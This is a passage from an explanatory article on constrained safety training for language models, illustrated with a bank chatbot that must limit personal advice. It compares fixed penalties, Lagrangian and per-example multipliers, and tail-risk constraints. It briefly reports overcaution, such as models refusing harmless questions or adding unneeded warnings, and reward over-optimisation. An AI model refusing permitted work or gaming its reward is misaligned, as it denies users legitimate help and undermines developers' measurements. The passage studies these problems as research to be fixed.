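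The weight sets how much performance training will trade for fewer violations. If performance is scored on a 100-point scale and violations are measured in percentage points, a weight of 2 means that training will trade up to two points of performance to remove one percentage point of violations. The right weight changes whenever the developer rescales the performance score, replaces the reward model or adds another penalty, so a weight that worked for an earlier model is only a starting guess for a new one.

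Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, counted the trials for a small network that reads handwritten digits and had to do without at least half of its parameters. They started from one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then kept trying the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

| Run | Penalty weight | Parameters still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
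| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They had agreed to stop within one percentage point of the target, so even the seventh run missed it slightly. The bank would have to fully retrain the model and recount violations at every step, and it has to find two weights together, one for advice and one for refusals.

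### Letting the weight adjust itself

The alternative is to keep the limit $\alpha$ in the problem:

$$\text{maximise} \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\theta) \le \alpha$$

The Lagrangian puts this into a form that gradient training can use, with the multiplier as the weight on the excess over the limit:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[\, R(\theta) - \lambda\,(v(\theta) - \alpha) \,\big]$$

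If a model is over the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the bracket arbitrarily low. The bracket for a model that meets the limit is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the model's performance. The best model by this standard is therefore the one that performs best among those that meet the limit.

Training alternates between two moves. It improves the model a little under the current multiplier, then changes the multiplier by a step size $s$ times the distance from the limit:

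$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + s\,(v - \alpha)\big)$$

The floor at zero is there because a negative multiplier would reward violations. Suppose the bank starts with a multiplier of 0, measures rates in percentage points and uses a step size of 1. With a limit of 0.5% and invented violation rates, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Violation rate | Rate minus limit | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
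|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | +3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.2% | +0.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | −0.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

By the third round, the chatbot's violation rate is slightly below the limit, so the multiplier falls. If the rate stayed at 0.4%, the multiplier would drop by another 0.1 each round until violations rose again. It can settle only where the rate equals the limit, or at zero if the chatbot would comply without any penalty. The bank therefore didn't have to guess the value of 4.1 in advance. Setting the step size to zero would keep the multiplier constant, which is how a fixed penalty works.

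Developers usually carry out these rounds within a single training run, updating the multiplier as they go, rather than retraining the model each time. In two experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, this took 5.2% and 1.6% longer than training with a fixed penalty. The limit on refusals has its own multiplier, which is updated by the same rule. If a multiplier never stops growing, the model often cannot meet the limit.

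The developer still has to choose a step size, but a poor step size does less damage than a poor fixed weight. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a simple classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed weights and then as step sizes. No fixed weight gave 70%; a weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached 70%, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest fixed weight. The comparison somewhat favours the multiplier, because it settled at about 1.83, between two neighbouring fixed weights. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked.

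Noise is a bigger problem for the bank than for that classifier because the bank's limit is so low. If exactly 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are violations, about 73% of batches of 64 answers contain none. The multiplier would drift down after most batches and jump after the others. Averaging the violation rate over many recent batches smooths this out but makes the multiplier respond more slowly.

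### A good model that no weight selects

Tuning is a nuisance, but a fixed weight can also fail however patiently the developer tunes it. Suppose the bank has three candidate models and, for this example, a looser limit of 1.5%:

| Candidate | Performance | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4% |
| B | 86 | 1.5% |
| C | 84 | 0% |

B is the best model the limit permits, but no fixed weight $w$ selects it. A scores $90 - 4w$, B scores $86 - 1.5w$ and C scores $84$. B beats A only if $w$ is above 1.6, and beats C only if $w$ is below 1.33. As the weight rises, the choice switches directly from A to C at $w = 1.5$, where B scores a quarter of a point less than both.

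A linear penalty can select only models on the outer edge of a chart of performance against violations. B is not on that edge because it lies just below the straight line from A to C, which passes through 86.25 at a violation rate of 1.5%.

The plain Lagrangian has the same gap, because subtracting the limit adds $1.5\lambda$ to every candidate's score and doesn't change the ranking. While the multiplier is below 1.5, training favours A, which breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1.5, training favours C, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Training would spend about 37.5% of its time on A and the rest on C, giving an average violation rate of 1.5%, which meets the limit, and an average performance of 86.25. No single candidate has both of these figures.

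A penalty on the squared excess over the limit behaves differently:

$$R(\theta) - w\,\max\big(0,\; v(\theta) - \alpha\big)^2$$

The penalty is now zero for B and C and $2.5^2 w$, or $6.25w$, for A. B has the highest score at every weight above 0.64, because A's score, $90 - 6.25w$, is then below B's 86.

Squaring the excess has a drawback that doesn't show up with only three candidates. If the bank can choose from a continuous range of models, going slightly over the limit adds almost no penalty, because the square of a small number is tiny. Training then tends to settle slightly above the limit, and closing the gap takes a very large weight, which makes gradient steps erratic.

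Augmented Lagrangian methods add a squared term to the ordinary multiplier, so that neither has to do all the work. When the multiplier is large enough for the penalty to be active, the objective is

$$R(\theta) - \lambda\,(v - \alpha) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(v - \alpha)^2$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the squared term. These are the candidates' scores under each rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Selected |
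|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1.5 | 84.00 | 83.75 | 84.00 | A or C |
| Lagrangian, multiplier 1.5 | 86.25 | 86.00 | 86.25 | A or C |
| Squared excess, weight 0.7 | 85.63 | 86.00 | 84.00 | B |
| Augmented Lagrangian, multiplier 1.5, $\rho/2 = 0.25$ | 84.69 | 86.00 | 85.69 | B |

With the multiplier at 1.5, a squared term of 0.25 is enough, whereas the squared penalty alone needed more than 0.64. Once training selects B, the rate equals the limit and the multiplier stops changing.

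The squared term also damps oscillation. Its gradient effectively replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \rho(v - \alpha)$, so the pressure on the model depends on the current excess as well as the accumulated past excess. Engineers call this combination proportional-integral (PI) control. A plain multiplier peaks when the rate first falls to the limit, so it keeps pushing the rate down. The extra term is zero at that moment and negative below the limit, where it reduces the pressure.

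Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights, a plain multiplier and a damped multiplier on a one-variable problem, minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ under a limit. Every fixed weight leads to one end of the range or the other. The plain multiplier oscillated or got stuck at an end, while the damped version found the right answer at every limit they tried. However, damping adds another setting to tune, which makes the method somewhat less convenient.

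### From fairness limits to chatbots

Much of this method came to machine learning through research on fairness. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) considered limits such as "approve loans at nearly the same rate for every group". They showed that, for any given multipliers, ordinary training on suitably weighted examples finds the best classifier, so setting the multipliers on the limits is equivalent to setting weights on the examples.

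Suppose a loan classifier approves one group, a quarter of all applicants, more often than average, and the multiplier on that excess has reached 0.1. Their formula adds $0.1/0.25 - 0.1 = 0.3$ to the cost of approving anyone in the group and subtracts 0.1 from the cost of approving anyone else. The example weights become:

| Applicant | Label "approve" | Label "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| In the over-approved group | 0.7 | 1.3 |
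| Everyone else | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The developer trains on these weights, measures the remaining gap, updates the multipliers and repeats. Halving the permitted optimisation error can take four times as many rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues accepted the jump from A to C. Their method keeps all the classifiers trained along the way and picks one at random for each decision. In the bank's example, A would answer 37.5% of questions and C would answer the rest. This mix meets the limit on average and scores higher than B, but the bank has to run two chatbots and knowingly give some customers the one that breaks the limit 4% of the time.

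On four datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the method matched or beat the older ones within statistical uncertainty. One older method, which set example weights once from the frequencies of groups and labels in the data, often left substantial disparity. A developer who calculates a weight of 8.3 from logged frequencies and never checks the retrained chatbot similarly risks missing the limit.

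*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier to chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learned from comparisons between answers and from labels marking answers as safe or harmful, so that a score above zero meant a harmful answer. Training maximised the average reward while holding the average cost under a threshold.

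Their update multiplied $\lambda$ by a factor instead of adding to it, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor. They also divided the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, so gradient steps did not grow with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 4$, helpfulness had 20% of the total weight and harm had 80%.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small, long-obsolete model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the test requests. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The multiplier wasn't responsible for all of the improvement, because between rounds the researchers searched for requests that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate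 weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The threshold in those runs was an average cost of 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards, in the cost model's own units. The 2.45% rate was a result of training, not a target. A bank using the method would still have to find by trial which average cost corresponds to 0.5%, and the answer could change because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

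Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers for a different purpose, to keep rewards from rising so far that quality fell. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling the human reply and another for having the same intent. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality improved and then declined. They found the points where the decline began and used them as targets. In the most successful version, training had to hold each reward at its target while keeping the model as close as possible to the original, and a multiplier could become negative to lower a reward that had passed its target.

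This version beat a fixed weighting given the same number of preliminary runs, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. For the bank, the same idea would mean capping a reward for confident, specific answers, since that reward is useful only until the chatbot starts recommending funds.

Keeping the multipliers stable took several improvised fixes. Moskovitz and colleagues used a function to squeeze them into a fixed range and removed most of the momentum, the carry-over from earlier updates, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high long after the model had met its targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the squeezing function also caused such a delay, and its later re-implementation uses a simple cut-off instead.

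A more basic weakness is that the standard convergence results apply to the average of all the models produced during training, whereas developers release the last one. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the problem is well behaved when optimising directly over behaviours, which can be mixed, but that training adjusts parameters instead. A chatbot samples its answers, so a single flexible model could perhaps learn to imitate a mix of A and C. That might make gaps like the one around B rarer in language models than in a list of three candidates, though none of these experiments measured this.

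Later researchers kept the constrained problem, but most changed how they solved it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) called updating the model and multiplier together more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, and proposed aligning the model in steps. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a modified update with guarantees for the final model. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), other successors include SafeDPO, which solves the problem with supervised learning, and HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. That paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model writes,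 without changing its parameters.

### Is a moving multiplier necessary?

In 2025, two groups of researchers drew apparently opposite lessons from this history. Ramirez and colleagues argued that developers with a non-negotiable requirement should stop using fixed penalties, because they can miss solutions, take effort to tune, and make developers harder to hold accountable. An outsider can check a stated limit, and relaxing it from 0.5% to 1% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight from 4.1 to 3 may have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

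Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argued for a fixed penalty and against multipliers, which they considered unstable and able to guarantee safety only on average over training. Their penalty acts only above the limit:

$$R(\theta) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; C(\theta) - d\big)$$

$C$ is the average score from a cost model and $d$ is the limit on that average. This penalty is the same as the squared penalty, but without the square. In the three-candidate example it selects B at any weight above 1.6, because the penalty on A is then larger than A's four-point advantage.

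They support it with a theorem: if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best model under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and performs at least as well as the best permitted model. The proof is short:

1. The best permitted model pays no penalty, so its score is its performance.
2. The winner under the penalty scores at least as much. Since a penalty can only lower a score, its performance must be at least as high too.
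3. If the winner exceeded the limit by more than $\epsilon$, its penalty would be larger than $R_{\max}$ and its score would be negative.
4. The best permitted model scores zero or more, so it would have won instead.

Step 4 requires rewards that are never negative. The theorem allows rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, which requires a weight twice as large. It also assumes that training finds the best possible model, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

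The required weight can be very large. If the bank's rewards run from 0 to 10 and it tolerates an excess of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, the formula gives a weight of 10,000. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trying several, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the models they trained. In one comparison, a weight of 30 pushed every tested answer into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. An ideal optimiser would not cause this loss, because a model that meets the limit incurs no penalty at any weight. One possible reason is noise, since some batches exceed the limit even when the true average meets it, and each of them triggers a full-strength correction.

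Their most useful experiment separates the penalty from the cost model. They trained a chatbot with each combination of their own components and those of Safe RLHF, and human reviewers judged the answers to requests from their own test collection:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
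| Pandit and colleagues | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the objective alone added 6.3 percentage points of safe answers, and changing the cost model alone added 11.3. Making both changes added 29.6 points, far more than the sum of 17.6, so the penalty seems to have helped most when the cost model's scores were good.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the violation itself, and Pandit and colleagues use a penalty of that kind. It keeps the limit in the objective, where anyone can read it. The tuning objection still applies, but less strongly, because the developer can keep raising the weight until the model complies and doesn't have to find one exact value. Pandit and colleagues still list the choice of weight as a limitation that depends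 on the task.

The plain multiplier can be unstable, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, and they propose damping it. Neither they nor Pandit and colleagues tested damping in the setting that matters to the bank. Ramirez and colleagues ran small classifiers and a one-variable problem, while Pandit and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model but compared their penalty with the undamped multiplier of Safe RLHF. The bank does not yet have strong evidence for choosing a damped multiplier over a penalty that applies above the limit, but it has good reason to prefer either to a penalty that ignores the limit.

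### The scores behind both methods

Whichever method the bank chooses, a scoring model determines what counts as a violation during training. Pandit and colleagues criticise the one in Safe RLHF for learning too much from comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful, and training raises that answer's harm score. Five answers to a request give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or harmful, and in a worked example this was enough for a safe answer to be scored as harmful. They also found that alarming words affected the model's scores, as when it rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

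On 1,000 labelled answers, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A gap this large suggests that the two groups applied the model or its cut-off differently.

The cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained on the same data did far better, flagging 22 of the 466 safe answers and missing 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. That would still not be accurate enough for the bank. At those error rates, a chatbot that never gave personal advice would appear to give it in 4.7% of its answers, more than nine times the permitted 0.5%. A multiplier would keep rising, and a penalty that applies only above the limit would never switch off. Either would push the chatbot away from anything the scorer mistakes for advice, such as an explanation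 of index funds. Missed violations are harder to notice. If a scorer flagged no harmless answers but missed half of the violations, the measured rate would be 0.5% when the true rate was 1%.

The bank could correct for known errors by aiming for a measured rate of about 5.2%, which is what a true rate of 0.5% would produce with that scorer. But the correction is fragile, since a rise in false alarms from 4.7% to 5.2% would produce the same measured rate even if the true rate were zero. The error rates are also likely to change during training, as the chatbot moves towards answers that the scorer rates favourably. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of mismatch by training against the worst case in a set of plausible scoring functions. The multiplier method is a special case in which the set contains one function for each multiplier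 value.

A simpler safeguard is to use the scorer only for the gradient, which needs a judgement on every answer, and have human reviewers estimate the violation rate used to adjust the multiplier or switch the penalty on. At a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 2,000 answers contains only about ten violations, so each estimate needs a large sample and the bank could make such an update only a few times per run.

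## Does a limit met on average hold in rare cases?

The bank's limit allows personal advice on up to 0.5% of investment questions, whichever questions those are. If 1% of the questions are about pension transfers, the chatbot could give personal advice on half of those and none of the others, and still comply. An average of graded scores can hide bad cases in the same way. If a scorer rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, a chatbot that scores 0.9 on 1% of requests and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.009.

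The tail of a distribution is its far end, in this case the small share of requests with the highest harm scores. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average over that share, often the worst 5%:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{1}{0.05\,n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } 5\%} c_i$$

In the example, the worst 5% of requests are the 1% that score 0.9 and another 4% that score 0, so the CVaR is 0.18. Here is the same chatbot beside two others with the same average:

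| Harm scores | Average | Share above 0.5 | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 on every request | 0.009 | 0% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 on 3% of requests | 0.009 | 0% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 on 1% of requests | 0.009 | 1% | 0.18 | 0.9 |

An average doesn't distinguish these chatbots. The worst-5% figure distinguishes the first from the other two, and only the third violates a cap on the share above 0.5.

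If scores are never negative and average at most $\xi$, no more than a fraction $\xi/\tau$ of requests can score $\tau$ or higher, so a tight limit on the average also restricts the tail. To be sure that at most 0.5% of answers score above 0.5, the bank would need an average of 0.0025 or less. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that the average alone can't give a better guarantee, using a distribution that, like the one in the table's last row, puts all the harm on a few requests.

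Safe RLHF allows negative costs, so it lacks even that guarantee. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this weakness "safety compensation". Late in training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF's average limit, but only a few were unsafe under the paper's own method, which counts negative costs as zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares whole distributions. At every level of harm, the share of answers above that level should be no larger than for the reference model.

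### Capping the share of examples that get worse

A chance constraint limits how often something bad may happen. Entesari and Fazlyab apply one to a set of requests paired with safe answers. For each pair they measure $\Delta_i$, the rise in the loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began, and require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means the safe answer has become about 10% less likely, so at most 5% of the safe answers may have their likelihood fall by more than that.

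As a smooth stand-in for the count, Entesari and Fazlyab use $\max(0,\, 1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau))$ with $\beta = 10$:

| Rise in loss | Count | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 |

The stand-in is never smaller than the count, so if its average is under 5%, the true share is too. With these settings it simplifies to $10\max(0, \Delta_i)$, so the method in effect limits the average worsening to 0.005, counting improved examples as zero. This limit is much stricter than the stated cap. Every worsened example also has the same weight in the gradient, however much it worsened.

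Training applies the constraint by correcting individual gradient steps. Let $g$ be the average of the stand-in minus $\alpha$, so that the constraint holds when $g \le 0$. The direction of each step is

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how fast the model may approach the limit, or must return to it. Suppose a model has two parameters, is exactly at the limit, and gets less safe only when the second parameter rises, so that $\nabla g = (0, 1)$. If the task calls for a step of $(3, 2)$, the correction changes it to $(3, 0)$. A step of $(3, -2)$ already makes the model safer and needs no correction. Here $\lambda$ does the job of a multiplier, but training calculates it afresh at each step instead of building it up from past violations.

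Entesari and Fazlyab tested this as a defence against harmful fine-tuning data, which can erode a model's earlier safety training. They first fine-tuned three models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 safe answers. They then taught each model a task from 1,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with harmful answers. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The harmful score is the share of 700 new harmful requests on which a moderation model put the probability of harm above 0.4. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B:

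| Stage or method | SST-2 harmful score | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 0.350 | 94.0% | 0.350 | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.546 | 97.3% | 0.637 | 63.3% |
| Chance constraint | 0.340 | 95.7% | 0.360 | 26.7% |

On film reviews, the constraint kept harm at its earlier level and reduced accuracy by less than two points. In mathematics, it removed most of the accuracy gain from plain fine-tuning, and the model ended slightly below the 28.0% it had scored before either round of training. Two other defences kept harm about as low on the mathematics task, but accuracy with them was only about 14%.

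The earlier level was itself high, since a harmful score of 0.340 means that the moderation model flagged about a third of the answers. On the film-review task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.786 before task training, 0.776 after training with the constraint and 0.910 after training without it. The initial round of safety training had raised its harmful score from 0.553. For the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, the 99th percentile of the harm probability barely fell, from 0.961 before task training to 0.947 after it. The bank could use such a constraint only after repairing its chatbot, to protect the chatbot while it learns about new products.

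Even then, the protection might be incomplete. Entesari and Fazlyab tested a version of the smaller Qwen model that had been trained for safety with a different method. Its harmful score rose from 0.204 to 0.378 during the film-review task, despite the constraint. They suggest that the loss on a fixed set of safe answers doesn't fully capture how the model behaves, and that their settings may not have suited the new starting point.

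Changing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 also had no consistent effect on the harmful score, which stayed between 0.300 and 0.320. The bank therefore couldn't set $\alpha$ to 0.005 and expect a violation rate of 0.5%. Each correction relied on a batch of only ten safety examples, too few to measure a share of 5%, let alone 0.5%. The corrections also roughly doubled the time per training step.

### One multiplier for each example

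In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) require every training example to meet the limit and give each one its own multiplier, which depends only on that example. Suppose the chatbot's chances of giving advice on three questions are 0.1%, 0.1% and 1%. The average, 0.4%, is within the bank's limit, so a shared multiplier would fall towards zero. With separate multipliers, the first two fall, but the third keeps rising until the chance of advice on that question meets the limit.

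In effect, training finds a weight for every example. That could help in the case where a tenth of the questions led to all the advice and a uniform weight of 8.3 was not enough. Hounie and colleagues also add the squared term of an augmented Lagrangian, which made the results much less sensitive to the step size in their tests.

Some examples can't meet the limit. If an annotator mistakenly marks "What is an index fund?" as a request to refuse, while the same question appears among those to answer, no model can satisfy both requirements. Their multipliers would grow for as long as training continued. The remedy is a learned relaxation, which gives each example some slack $u_i$ at a price:

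$$\ell_i \le \varepsilon + u_i, \qquad \text{cost} = \beta u_i^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the example's constraint score, $\varepsilon$ is the limit, and $\lambda_i$ is the example's multiplier. Adding a little slack lowers the constraint term by $\lambda_i$ per unit and raises the slack penalty by $2\beta u_i$ per unit, so the two balance when $\lambda_i = 2\beta u_i$. If $\beta$ is 10 and an example can't get within 0.3 of its limit, its multiplier settles at 6 instead of growing indefinitely.

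For the safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues used Llama-7B, a model from 2023, and roughly 12,000 unsafe requests about violence, financial crime and privacy. Training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model while requiring, much as in the bank's case, that the probability of a standard refusal be high on every unsafe request and low on every safe one. On test data, the average violation among the worst 5% of examples was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with one multiplier on the average and 0.09 with a multiplier per example. The model trained with a multiplier per example also stayed closest to the reference model on harmless requests.

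They then compared helpfulness among models that refused essentially all unsafe requests. GPT-5.1 judged each model's answers to ordinary instructions against those of the starting model, for which the win rate is 50% by definition:

| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Answers rated harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier on the average | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| One multiplier per example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
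| Per example, relaxed ($\beta = 20$) | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Per example, relaxed ($\beta = 5$) | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

Full refusal lowered helpfulness by about 9 points with the average limit and 5 with individual multipliers. The relaxation recovered most of the loss, but only by excusing a large share of real violations, which the bank could not accept.

The refusal figures may be inaccurate, because any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a refusal, whatever came next. The harmlessness ratings come from a learned cost model and use a different set of requests. These ratings barely differ between the first two rows, so the clearer advantage is in helpfulness.

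A developer might hope to get the same result by tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty. Hounie and colleagues checked this on a search task, in which a model had to score the correct passage above nine others by a set margin while otherwise favouring short passages. The ranking score below is 1 if the correct passage always comes first, and the violations are in the model's own scoring units:

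| Method | Worst-5% violation | Ranking score | Average length of top three (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, loosest | 112 | 0.505 | 45 |
| Average limit, strictest | 145 | 0.637 | 64 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 224 | 0.394 | 44 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 112 | 0.594 | 62 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 21 | 0.619 | 72 |
| One multiplier per example | 1.5 | 0.743 | 67 |

Tightening the average limit improved results for the typical query but not for the worst ones. Hounie and colleagues conclude that larger fixed penalties also left the largest violations mostly unchanged. Their figures are less clear-cut, since the heaviest penalty cut the worst-5% violation to about a tenth of its value under the lightest. But the model trained with the heaviest penalty chose longer passages than the one with individual multipliers and still ranked them worse. A single weight must be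 high enough for the hardest example, and that same weight then applies to all the others.

Individual multipliers add almost nothing to training time, because each is one number that training updates from a loss it has already computed. The more serious problem is that their effect may not generalise. With an earlier set of safety data, the method changed the distribution of violations on training examples but left it almost identical on test examples. Hounie and colleagues then switched to the data described above, keeping only requests on which more than two annotators agreed unanimously. In a separate experiment on preference pairs, the model ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a model trained with a standard method, but did no better on test pairs.

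A large weight on a hard example may simply lead the model to memorise it. A multiplier on one pension question would help only if the chatbot generalised from it to others, so if the bank used this method, it would need to measure the worst 5% on questions kept out of training.

### Answers too rare to turn up in training

The methods so far focus on requests that a model handles badly. A model can also give a terrible answer to an ordinary request once in a million attempts. At that rate, a service that answers a billion questions would produce about 1,000 such answers, while a training run that sampled a million answers would contain one on average.

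*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which corrects bad answers less often as they become rarer. Training only on the worst 5% of sampled answers wouldn't solve this, since it discards 95% of the samples and still depends on the model to produce the failures.

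Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad answers. Its target is

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the main model's probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward. Suppose the main model gives a bad answer with reward −5 on 0.1% of attempts and a good answer with reward 3 on the rest. At $\beta = 1$, the bad answer makes up about 75% of the target distribution. Because the target includes $p(y)$, it favours bad answers that the main model is still relatively likely to give, and it shifts as that model changes.

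The second model only approximates this target, so importance weights correct for the difference. The main model then trains on its own answers with ordinary reinforcement learning and, at the same time, on the bad answers that the second model found, which are given a negative weight.

In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a very small and old model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With completions this short, they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe continued to reduce it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

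They then tested models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 requests, some of them adversarial, with answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of very bad answers. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised strings of text, though that test used only ten requests. Both tests counted an answer as very bad if it scored below a cut-off on the same reward model used in training. The results therefore can't show whether people would have found fewer bad answers.

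RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still outperformed the others when training was close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, which lets the model keep improving for longer, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice the updates did far better than RePULSe. RePULSe also produces a model trained to write harmful answers, which the developer has to keep secure.

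Such failures are also hard to measure because they are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples by drawing them from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting the results.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines forecasts of a model's worst failures in use, extrapolated from the highest risk scores in testing. On real user requests marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate, using the forecast error as the loss. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered worst-case risk at least about as much as training against the risk directly. For the bank, a predictable failure rate might be nearly as valuable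 as a lower one, because the bank could decide before release whether the rate was acceptable.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Entesari and Fazlyab tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, Hounie and colleagues up to 7 billion, and Zhao and colleagues up to 1 billion. Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe could have more trouble with a model that is already well trained, because the second model would find few bad answers to learn from. The bank's chatbot, which gives advice on 4% of investment questions, would give plenty of bad answers at first, but far fewer as it approached a limit much stricter than 0.5%.

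## What does the retrained model lose in general performance?

A chatbot that has learned to stay within its limit may get worse at unrelated work, such as comparing two mortgages. It may also refuse harmless questions it used to answer, or end every answer with an unneeded warning. These losses arise in different ways, so a test for one can easily miss the others.

Unrelated abilities suffer because every task uses the same parameters. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the loss on violations and $g_B$ the gradient of the loss on another task, such as arithmetic. A small step that reduces violations changes the arithmetic loss by about

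$$L_B(\theta - \eta\, g_V) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta \; g_V \cdot g_B$$

If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps both tasks. But if $g_V = (2, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 1)$, their dot product is −1, and a step with $\eta = 0.01$ raises the arithmetic loss by about 0.01. Training won't correct this increase unless the developer has included arithmetic in the objective.

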